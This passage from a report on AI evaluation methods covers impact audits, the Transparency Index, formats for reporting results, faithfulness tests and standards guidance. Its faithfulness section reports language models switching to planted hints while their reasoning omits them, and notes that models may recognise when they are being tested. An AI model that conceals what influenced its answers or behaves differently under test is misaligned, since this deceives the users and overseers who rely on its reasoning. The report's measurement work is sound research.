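2. They hold four core interviews, with 218 questions in all. An organisational lead answers questions about how the project is run and about its social, environmental and economic effects. A technical lead answers questions about the model and data and about the system's own sustainability.
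3. If necessary, they also interview users or people affected by the system.
4. They label passages in the transcripts and documents by criterion, then rate the project on each of 32 criteria, using a five-step scale from green to red.

The interviews cover matters that no benchmark would, such as why the project needs AI at all and whether the people it affects had a say in its design. Interviewers also ask for a "theory of change", an account of how the project's work will lead to the intended benefit.

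Züger and colleagues had completed two audits when they wrote the paper and planned to cover 15 projects. HIIG's *Impact AI* describes the current version of the audit method, which has seven steps and 25 criteria. The first published case is Full Fact AI, a British fact-checking organisation's software for monitoring the media and picking out claims worth checking. People still decide whether a claim is true. HIIG's report on the software lists strengths, possible improvements and recommendations.

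An audit like this can reveal flaws in a project's theory of change, but it cannot show whether the project had its intended effects. To find out whether Full Fact AI leaves the public better informed, researchers would need to know what fact-checkers would have caught without it and whether readers changed their minds. Most of the evidence comes from the project's own leaders, and interviews with users are optional. Participation is also voluntary, so projects with something to hide will probably not take part.

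The ratings are also difficult to compare. The criteria have changed since Züger and colleagues argued that projects remain comparable because most questions and all the criteria stay the same. Their paper also leaves descriptions of the best and worst case for each rating to future work. Without these, one auditor may choose yellow where another would choose green. Having two teams rate the same transcripts separately would show how often this happens.

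### Do tests before release predict later effects?

Keller and colleagues list this among the open questions of measurement science. Direct checks seem to be scarce for generative AI, and one of the clearest examples concerns an older kind of system. In 2021 Wong, Otles and colleagues published an independent test of software that many US hospitals were already using to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The developer had reported accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83, measured as the chance that the software gives a higher risk score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect software would score 1. On records of 27,697 patients at one hospital, the researchers measured 0.63, and the software missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Even this study did not test whether the warnings saved lives.

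Controlled trials provide partial evidence about chatbots and agents. In the trials of medical advice and laboratory work described earlier, models with high test scores gave people little or no measurable help. Tests are also likely to miss some effects. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that some behaviour appears only over time, when a model has long-term goals or repeated contact with the same person.

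To check properly whether test scores predict harm, researchers would need to record many models' scores before release and compare them with the rate of some harm afterwards. Few models are similar enough to include. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5 between scores and harm, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.86, so the scores could predict harm well or not at all. Also, if a test reveals a danger and the developer fixes it, the harm never occurs and the test looks like a false alarm. Researchers could avoid this problem by studying scores that played no part in the decision to release.

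### Effects without agreed metrics

Trust, concentration of power and changes in public debate are difficult to measure, partly because people disagree about how to define them. Economists can measure market concentration by adding the squares of companies' market shares. A market split equally among four companies scores 0.25, while a market where one company has 70 percent and three others have 10 percent each scores 0.52. But the result depends on whether the market is defined as chatbots, computing power or chips, and market shares do not capture a company's influence over laws or over what people read. These effects also spread through whole societies, so there are few unaffected places to use for comparison.

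For *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues asked more than 48,000 people in 47 countries the same questions and found that 46 percent were willing to trust AI systems. The survey can be repeated to track changes over time, but nobody can say whether 46 percent is too high or too low without knowing how trustworthy the systems are. One person might follow a chatbot's advice 90 percent of the time when it is right and 80 percent of the time when it is wrong, while another follows it 80 percent of the time when it is right and 20 percent when it is wrong. The first person trusts the chatbot more, but the second is much better at telling when to trust it. A survey of attitudes cannot show this difference, and usage records can show it only if someone checks whether the advice was right and whether each person followed it.

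Measures of public debate have a similar gap between what is easy to count and what matters. Full Fact reports that false content made with AI now makes up nearly a quarter of what it checks. That share depends on which claims its staff choose to check, and the organisation asks how many of these pieces cause harm. Answering that would require data on who saw each piece, who believed it and what they did as a result.

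## Audits of what developers disclose

Outside testers can study a model's answers, but unless the developer publishes the information, they usually can't find out what data the model was trained on, how much electricity the training used or what the people who labelled the data earned. Disclosure audits check what developers publish against a fixed list of questions and score the result.

### Model cards and system cards

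Much of this information appears, if anywhere, in a model card or system card, a document that a developer releases with a model. Researchers proposed model cards in 2019 as a template for describing a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. System cards, proposed later, explain how the parts of a larger system work together. Customers and regulators often rely on the results in these documents instead of running their own tests.

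Developers decide for themselves what to disclose. Reuel and colleagues describe model and system cards as fairly standard, but find that the cards differ widely in which evaluations they report. Other formats, such as datasheets for training data, are not widely used. The researchers suggest that developers fear revealing possible unlawful use of data.

### How the Transparency Index works

The best-known audit covers developers of foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many uses. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe its third edition, which took a year to produce:

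1. The team wrote 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. There are 34 on "upstream" resources such as data, labour and computing power, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on "downstream" matters such as users, policies and effects.
2. They asked 23 companies to report on their most important model by answering every question. Seven agreed.
3. They wrote reports on six other major companies from public sources, with help from an AI agent. On average, the agent found information that the team had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that the team had found on 8. It also returned irrelevant material, so people checked everything it found.
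4. Two team members independently scored each company on each indicator, then discussed any disagreements.
5. Each company had a week to respond to its first scores. Corrections and new information raised the average by 9.7 points.

A company's final score is the number of indicators it satisfies. The scorers agreed on 89.4 percent of their initial decisions. The average score at that stage was about 31, so two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree 57 percent of the time. Correcting for chance gives a kappa of about 0.75, far above the agreement between experts judging research proposals, which is a much harder task than checking whether a document contains a particular fact.

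| Company | Score | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | Index team |
| Google | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Index team |
| Meta | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | Index team |
| Mistral | 18 | Index team |
| Midjourney | 14 | Index team |
| xAI | 14 | Index team |

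The companies' average score was 40.7. They disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, satisfying 15 percent of the indicators on average. They also disclosed little about how people use their models (25 percent), computing power (26 percent) and the models' impact (29 percent). They disclosed much more about their release procedures and acceptable use policies (69 percent each). Ten companies disclosed none of the key information on the environmental impact of building their models.

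The companies' disclosures about testing were often too limited to be useful. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that others would need to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers cannot judge how much contamination raised the scores.

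IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list. But IBM sells mainly to businesses, which have reasons to ask about data and risks, and it reported that its Granite 3 8B model cost only $10 million in total. Wan and colleagues found that developers disclosed the least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most of it.

With a sample this small, a single company can considerably change a comparison between groups. The five developers that release their models' weights averaged 50 points, against 35 for the other eight. Without IBM, the first group's average drops to 39.

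### Did transparency really fall?

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, a summary of the findings, notes that 2025 was the first edition to update the original indicators. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from old ones and nine were unchanged. Some also became stricter. A company could once earn a point for any clear description of several abilities, even one as broad as "text generation". It now has to list the abilities it specifically trained into the model during the later stages of development.

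The group of companies assessed also changed, which accounts for most of the fall. The averages below come from the published scores. One is approximate because the official results page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives AI21 Labs' decline only as less than 10 points.

| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 14 companies in 2024 | 58 |
| Nine companies in both editions, 2024 scores | about 55 |
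| The same nine companies, 2025 scores | 49 |
| All 13 companies in 2025 | 41 |

Only about 6 points of the 17-point drop come from lower scores at companies scored in both years. Most of the rest comes from the addition of DeepSeek, Alibaba, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged 21.5. Much of the 6-point decline comes from Mistral, which fell by 37 points and did not write its own report in 2025. The seven companies that wrote reports in both years lost at most 2 points on average, but their individual changes varied widely, with IBM rising 31 points and Meta falling 29.

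Some major developers became more secretive, but the 17-point fall is a poor measure of how much, because the questions also changed. Specific information that companies stopped publishing is better evidence. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data and the computing power, energy and emissions involved in training. In 2025 it disclosed none of these for its newer model. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Companies also became less willing to take part. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies that the team contacted submitted reports, compared with 7 of 23 in 2025.

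The 2025 edition, published that December, appears to be the latest. Wan and colleagues expected EU rules on summaries of training data to improve scores in the next one.

### Reporting on social effects

The index covers the whole business of developing a model, so it devotes few indicators to any one social effect. Reuel and colleagues looked more closely at the seven lower-level categories in the framework by Solaiman and colleagues, such as bias, privacy and environmental costs. They collected 186 reports that developers had published when releasing models and 248 later sources, mostly from third parties. They scored the detail of the reporting in each category from 0 to 3:

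- 0: the source reports no evaluation.
- 1: it mentions the subject vaguely, for example "We check for bias".
- 2: it gives a concrete result, such as a benchmark score, with little about the method.
- 3: it gives enough detail for a reader to understand the result and put it in context.

First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. Reuel and colleagues did not judge whether the evaluations were sound. A fully documented test of something meaningless could score 3, so the higher third-party average doesn't show that those tests were better.

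The two averages also seem to measure different things. The researchers searched for third-party studies on each subject, but they scored each developer's report on all seven subjects and gave 0 for any it left out. An excellent study of bias alone would average only 0.43 across the seven subjects (3/7), so the third-party average can hardly include zeros for subjects a study did not set out to cover. Much of the gap therefore reflects what developers leave out, which is still a serious problem for subjects on which only they have the facts.

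The clearest example is the labour of data workers and content moderators, which only 8 percent of developers' reports covered. Third parties added almost no information, since outsiders seldom know whom a company hired or what it paid them.

Reporting on environmental costs has declined. Reuel and colleagues date the decline from the third quarter of 2023, but it appears to have begun earlier, since their quarterly average fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.5 a year later and 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. The 2022 figure covers only four models, and the mix of developers changed over time, so comparisons within one company are more reliable. Meta, for instance, reported bias evaluations in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for its latest release.

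The researchers also interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers. One said companies often run such evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said the environment had become a touchy subject and companies reported nothing to avoid looking bad. Some obstacles were practical. One interviewee complained that certain suppliers of computing power would not reveal even a data centre's postcode, which a developer needs to estimate emissions from the local grid. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these motives are, but the motives fit the pattern in the reports. Developers disclosed environmental data in earlier years, so they must have been able to collect it.

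### What a disclosure score leaves out

Every indicator in the Transparency Index counts equally. A company gets one point for publishing a log of changes to its model, which all 13 companies did, and one point for publishing the computing power used in its final training run, which only IBM and Writer did. The scores for separate topics are more useful than the total to readers with a particular concern. For example, Anthropic scored 14 points more than DeepSeek overall but satisfied none of the nine indicators on computing power, while DeepSeek satisfied four.

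Earning a point also doesn't mean the information is accurate, because the scorers assessed companies' disclosures without auditing their records. Even accurate figures can leave very different impressions. Meta put the emissions from training Llama 4 at 1,999 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent based on local electricity grids, and at zero after counting its purchases of clean energy. Either figure would probably have earned the point. The index also gives credit to a company that says it lacks a piece of information and names the supplier that has it, which is fair to the company but still leaves the public without the information.

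The scores partly reflect the effort companies put into reporting. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and those whose reports the team wrote averaged 25. Companies can include unpublished facts, while the team could only search for existing ones. But companies that decline to take part may also be more secretive. To separate the two explanations, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators based on things anyone can find, such as open weights or terms of use. Companies that wrote reports satisfied 4.6 of these on average, and the others satisfied 3.5. This gap is proportionally much smaller than the gap in total scores, which suggests that writing a report matters a lot to the total score.

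There can be good reasons for secrecy, which are overlooked when an index counts every undisclosed fact as a failure. Google argues that disclosing details of its training data could help people poison it by planting harmful material. It also fears that figures for computing power, combined with other details, would help competitors and attackers work out how it builds its models. For each of 27 indicators, Anthropic said the information was proprietary.

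These arguments are stronger for some facts than for others. Describing a model's architecture in detail could help a rival, but it is harder to see how disclosing what data workers earn would. Security does not always require withholding information either. Eight companies, including Anthropic and Google, described in general terms how they protect their models from theft.

The case for disclosing computing power is less clear-cut. Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, argue that companies should have to publish how much they use, because outsiders need the figures to understand what drives progress and the companies already track them. Those reasons wouldn't fully address Google's worry about what rivals could learn by combining the figure with other facts. Publishing it to one significant figure might be a reasonable compromise, since this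 would show growth between generations of models without revealing much about any particular design.

Some information could go to a regulator or an approved researcher instead of the public. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) want companies to first ask who needs the information and for what decision. The article discusses disclosure recommendations from Partnership on AI, a non-profit where Wallace works and which Allison-Hope advises. Allison-Hope and Wallace's approach would make disclosure more useful, but it would also make scoring harder, because an auditor who sees only public documents cannot give credit for what a company tells a regulator in confidence.

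### Common formats for reporting results

Even published test results are hard to use if every developer reports them differently. One model, LLaMA 65B, has published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 percent on the same knowledge test, MMLU, because the evaluators used different harnesses. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, present a shared format and a public database that keeps both scores, along with information that helps explain the difference. Each record describes one run of an evaluation:

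- Source: who ran the evaluation, whether they were independent of the developer, and where the result comes from.
- Model: which model they tested and how they got access to it.
- Settings: the temperature, the maximum length of an answer and so on.
- Results: the metric, whether a high score is good or bad, and the margin of error.
- Individual answers (optional): each prompt, the model's reply and its mark.

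The entry for the metric can prevent simple mistakes. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. On the same text, Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.5 if the evaluator averages the error over tokens and 8.8 if over words. A reader who saw both figures labelled only "perplexity" might conclude that they came from two models, one much better than the other.

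By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Software converts the output of three popular harnesses automatically. But most records are incomplete. On average across the 31 source formats, only 23 percent of results included the temperature, and 30 percent included the number of samples used to estimate uncertainty. The format also works best for text-based tests of a single model, and only partly supports human votes and multi-agent systems.

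*Evaluation Cards* builds on this database, adds information about the benchmarks and models, and displays everything together. It classifies each score at up to five levels. For example, GPT-5's score of 99.4 percent on "MATH" is listed under the MATH family of benchmarks, the Artificial Analysis collection, the MATH-500 benchmark, its advanced mathematics section and the accuracy metric. Researchers see the technical details, and other readers get a summary in plain language. The tool flags four kinds of problem but gives no grades.

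| Question | What the tool found in the public record |
|---|---|
| Could someone else repeat the evaluation? | 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting |
| Is there enough documentation to interpret the score? | The median benchmark had 10.7% of the recommended information |
| Who reported the result? | For 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result |
| Do different organisations get similar results? | In 94 of 181 groups of results, scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold |

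The threshold is the same for every benchmark and does not account for random variation, so some of the disagreements on small benchmarks may be due to chance. The database may also lack some settings that are available in a paper or a log, because a contributor copied only the headline score from a leaderboard.

Both projects accept partial records, since strict requirements would exclude most existing results and discourage contributors. But this lets developers keep leaving out the same details. For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, both the developer and a third party had reported results. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, and the third parties' records contained 16.6 percent of them on average. Leaderboards could refuse new results that lack these settings. Reporting them would take developers very little extra work, because they already have to choose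 the settings to run the test.

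## Tests of whether explanations are accurate

Even full disclosure may not explain an individual decision, such as the refusal of a loan. US law requires lenders to state the principal reasons for a refusal. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that those reasons must reflect the real basis of the decision.

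An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it reflects what caused the output. If a program refuses an applicant because of her postcode, the explanation "your income is too low" may convince everyone and still be false. Asking people what they think of an explanation can only establish whether it is plausible, and most researchers don't even do that. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found human studies in only 128 of 18,254 papers. To test faithfulness, evaluators have to experiment on the system itself.

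### Removing what an explanation names

If an explanation names the features that mattered, removing them should change the output. Two common measures of this, for a loan refusal, are

comprehensiveness = probability of refusal − probability without the named features

sufficiency = probability of refusal − probability with only the named features

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

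A hypothetical program has two rules for refusing applicants. One applies to people with both missed payments and high debts, and the other to people with both a low income and a new job. The probability of refusal is 90 percent if either rule applies and 10 percent otherwise. One applicant has all four problems, and two explanations each name two of them.

| Named features | Refusal without them | Refusal with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
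|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, high debts | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Missed payments, low income | 10% | 10% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The second explanation is better on comprehensiveness and the first on sufficiency, and this disagreement is not due to a mistake. An applicant who wants a loan next year would prefer the second, because fixing those two problems would be enough, while an inspector checking whether the bank followed its rules would prefer the first, because it gives one complete rule. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur between any two of three measures: comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. Infidelity applies to explanations that give each feature a weight. It is the average squared difference between the change in output that the weights predict and the actual change.

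Removing part of an input is also difficult. A loan program needs some value for income, and entering zero describes a person with no income, which is itself a reason for refusal. With images, evaluators often cover the removed part with a black patch, and the output may then change because the input looks unlike anything in the training data. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes retraining the model on the altered data as one remedy, but the evaluator is then testing a different model from the one that produced the output. *F-Fidelity* (2024) proposes a milder version, in which the evaluator briefly trains the model on inputs with random parts missing and removes no more than that amount during the test.

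Methods for producing explanations often disagree about the same output. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found frequent disagreement among six methods tested on four datasets and eight models. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84 percent encountered such disagreements in their daily work, and they had no principled way to resolve them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review, reports that the methods' rankings of features typically have a correlation below 0.5. It argues that many of these disagreements are not errors, because the methods calculate different things. For example, one method may compare an applicant with the average applicant, and another may compare the applicant with a blank form.

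Tests of faithfulness also disagree. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two tests gave opposite results for 48 percent of explanations on one set of questions, averaged over four models. A company that can choose both the explanation method and the test has a good chance of finding a combination that gives a favourable result.

### Planting a known cause

Evaluators can also supply the cause themselves. They ask a language model a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C". If the model switches from B to C, the hint is the likely reason. The evaluators then check whether the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its answer, acknowledges the hint:

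disclosure rate = switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

If a model switches to the hinted answer on 200 questions and its reasoning acknowledges the hint on 50 of them, its acknowledgement rate is 25 percent. Chen and others (2025) measured rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times.

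Young used two methods to decide whether the reasoning acknowledged a hint. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged every case. In the other, a program searched for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to a panel of three models. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used a slightly different selection of cases from the same data to count how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint but the answer shown to the user did not.

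| Model | Disclosure rate, Claude as judge | Disclosure rate, phrases and panel | In the reasoning but not the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 93.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 19.6% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 32.6% |
| All 12 models | 69.7% | 82.6% | 55.4% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the 12 with one judging method and first with the other. Disclosure also varied with the type of hint. With Claude as judge, the models disclosed 79 percent of hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 36 percent of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. The last column matters most to ordinary users, who may never open the reasoning. Someone who reads only GPT-OSS-120B's answers would almost never learn about the hint.

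In Young's study, newer models did better. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 15 points above DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 12 points above the older QwQ-32B. Comparisons between studies are much less reliable, since R1 scored 39 percent in one and 75 percent in the other. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to R1 may explain the gap.

Some switches are ordinary variation between runs, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that tests of faithfulness should account for this. If a model would switch to C on 2 questions in 100 without the hint, and does so on 10 in 100 with it, then a fifth of the switches have nothing to do with the hint. As with the matched CVs, repeating the unchanged question would show how often the model switches without the hint.

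In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that reasoning can leave out a hint and still be faithful in what it includes. They replaced reasoning that had failed the hint test with three dots. In many of their experiments this changed the answer in over 20 percent of cases, so the reasoning had mattered. They also sampled many responses to each question. One small model, given the professor hint, acknowledged it at least once in 16 tries about 90 percent of the time. But a 13 percent chance on each try would be enough to produce that result (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89), and a user normally sees only one response. With two other kinds of hint, extra tries made little difference. The objection is right that an omission doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false, but the omission is still a problem for someone who needs to know about that particular influence.

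Tests that plant hints in questions work less well on the newest models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) quotes the model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic admitted it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Mayne, Kang and colleagues expect these tests to become less informative as models stop following hints. This has happened only partly. Newer Claude models still follow hints, though less often when the hint is wrong. If a model follows 2 percent of wrong hints, an evaluator needs 5,000 questions to collect 100 cases. Several companies now show only a summary of a model's reasoning, so outsiders can test only the summary. An odd hint may also help a model recognise that it is being tested.

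### Predicting what the system will do next

A good explanation should help people predict what the system will do in a similar case. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), a model answers that dolphins swim and explains that "all aquatic animals swim". A reader would expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the reader, even though the answer about dolphins was correct.

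Mayne and colleagues measure how much of the possible improvement an explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80 percent of the time without explanations and 86 percent with them, the gain is 30 percent (0.06/0.20). The team tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. One case might describe a patient who may have heart disease, and the other a patient who differs in one or two details. Five other language models made the predictions. Explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack.

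Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

These results are more favourable than those from planted hints, but the two are compatible, because a model can fail to mention a professor's opinion and still accurately describe how it weighs age and chest pain.

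People seem to benefit less from explanations than models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, before and after they saw its explanation of a related answer. Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, a gain of only 5 percent on the measure above. With about 700 predictions in each condition, the rise could easily be due to chance. Confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a convincing detail that was irrelevant to the new question. GPT-4 is an old model and the study was small, but the results show why evaluators should measure accuracy and confidence separately. Language models making the same kind of prediction improved by 15 points or more on average, and they matched the participants'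 predictions only about 60 percent of the time, so they are a poor substitute for human users.

People also find it hard to tell which parts of a model's reasoning mattered. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025), 80 people read reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 on simple mathematics problems and chose which of four earlier sentences would, if removed, change a later one. They were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The test may be harsher than it looks, because the correct choice in one example was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", and removing a sentence like that may change the wording that follows without changing how the problem is solved.

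Prediction tests have a weakness, because an explanation can predict a system's decisions without naming their cause. If a loan program relies on postcode, and people in poor areas tend to have low incomes, "low income" will predict most of its decisions. The explanation fails only on unusual cases, such as a rich applicant in a poor area, so the test result depends on whether the evaluator includes such cases.

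### Why no metric has become standard

Most outputs have no known true cause to check a metric against, but evaluators can sometimes find a cause by experiment. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that looks for strange behaviour in a model's responses, then edits the prompt to find what causes it. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. An investigation costs only $1 to $2, but it shows the effect of one edit, and other causes may remain hidden.

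Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test three tools that read a model's internal activity. Another AI model predicted which edits would change the behaviour, and it was no more accurate with any of the tools than when it read only the conversation. All three tools had helped in earlier tests, in which researchers had trained a model to have a hidden quirk. Success at finding a planted quirk may therefore be weak evidence that a tool can explain ordinary behaviour.

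Even if causes were known, different users would need different explanations, as the loan example showed. A doctor needs to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, while a developer wants to find the feature that caused an error. Shanklin and colleagues examined a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing the reasons in a refusal notice. They concluded that the law and the purpose of the notice justify some of the procedure's design choices but leave others open.

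Researchers can calibrate tests of explanation accuracy on systems whose workings they already know. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) describes using a decision tree, whose rules people can read directly. *XAI-Units* (2025) supplies hand-built models that each have one known behaviour, and *MIB* (2025) includes a small language model trained to contain a known mechanism.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, altered what language models treat as fact. For example, one version of a model treats Berlin as the capital of France, and another treats London as the capital. Both answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. For the first version, a good metric should score the explanation "because Berlin is the capital" higher than "because London is the capital". All seven metrics they tested often did no better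 than chance.

Calibration can also show which way of replacing a model's signals gives more reliable scores. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied explanations that identify a "circuit", the small part of a model that produces a behaviour. Evaluators usually test a circuit by replacing the signals from the rest of the model. Geng and colleagues compared the known mechanism of one model with altered circuits of the same size. When they replaced the other signals with zeros, the worse circuit got the higher faithfulness score in 72 percent of comparisons. When they used signals recorded from other prompts, this happened in 1 percent. The comparison favoured recorded signals, because the researchers also used them to decide which circuit was better, but the difference is too large to ignore. Recorded signals still led to errors on ordinary language models,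 where the worse of two circuits found by automated search scored higher in 13 to 24 percent of pairs.

The main objection to calibration is that the systems it uses are small or artificial, so a test that works on them may still fail on a large commercial model. Calibration is therefore better at ruling tests out than at showing that they work. If a test cannot identify the right explanation for a hand-built model, there is little reason to rely on it for a model that nobody fully understands.

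## Written standards and how to combine the evidence

Evaluators make many choices that affect a result, such as which harness to use or what help a control group gets. Government institutes and standards bodies have begun to write guidance on these choices. Almost all of it is voluntary, and much is still in draft. Most of it also covers one kind of evidence at a time, but someone choosing an AI system has to weigh several kinds together.

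### The main documents and their force

NIST wrote its draft on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, for technical staff who evaluate language models and agents. It covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. In early December 2026, NIST's list of publications from its AI centre included no final version. Nobody has to follow the draft, but suppliers will have little choice if contracts start to require tests that follow NIST's practices. The centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for US government agencies, to support evaluation during procurement.

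The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to law. The AI Act obliges developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art protocols. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. These aims can conflict. In METR's second trial, letting participating developers choose which of their own tasks to submit helped external validity but damaged internal validity.

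International standards from ISO/IEC are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, and auditors can certify that it does so. The certificate is weak evidence of how well any particular model performs. European standards for the AI Act will have more force, because the law presumes that a company complies if it follows them. The bodies writing them missed their 2025 deadline.

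NIST also writes "zero drafts", early texts that it gives to standards bodies to speed up their work. One covers documentation of models and datasets. The other covers testing, and NIST wants it to fit with ISO/IEC's testing standards. The texts will probably change before a standards body adopts them.

| Document | Subject | Status | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks | Draft, January 2026; comments closed 31 March | Voluntary |
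| NIST AI 200-2 (TEVV-Athlon) | Assessments designed for one organisation | Draft, August 2026; comments closed 6 October | Voluntary |
| NIST SP 2400-801 | Uplift | Draft, November 2026; open for comment | Voluntary |
| NIST zero drafts | Testing; documentation | Outline (July 2025) for testing; public draft for documentation | None until a standards body adopts them |
| International network's guidance | Automated tests by third parties | Complete, July 2026 | Voluntary |
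| EU code of practice | Developers' duties, including evaluation | Final, July 2025 | Voluntary, but the law behind it is binding |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213, 42001 and 12792 | Accuracy of classifiers; management of AI; transparency terms | Final, 2022, 2023 and 2025 | Voluntary |
| European standard prEN 18286 | Quality management under the AI Act | Draft, October 2025 | Voluntary, with a legal advantage once the EU recognises it |

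### The network's guidance on automated tests

*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), is the most detailed finished guidance on automated tests. The network has ten members, including the US, the UK, Japan, Kenya and the EU. The guidance builds on NIST's draft and is meant for third-party evaluators who use existing tests.

Under the guidance, evaluators should always score every model's outputs in the same way, but they may adapt prompts and settings to each model to find out the best it can do. ARC Prize's two results for GPT-6 Astra, which came from different harnesses, could therefore both follow the guidance, and readers would at least learn which settings produced each score.

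The network also recommends against improving prompts on the same questions that produce the final score, a common mistake in elicitation. It suggests three separate sets: two to five questions for first experiments, 70 to 80 percent of the questions for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the final test. This split makes scores on small benchmarks less precise. On GPQA-Diamond, for example, the final test might have only 50 of the 198 questions. For a model that gets 80 percent right, the margin of error would grow from about 6 points either way to 11. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the tuning set matters more. With 30 questions for tuning and 168 for the final test, the margin would stay at about 6 points.

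Under the guidance, evaluators should also check AI graders against human judgements, keep full logs and report any sign that a model suspected it was being tested. They should also compare early results with published scores, because a company hosting a model may run it in a weakened form, for example with a lower limit on text length.

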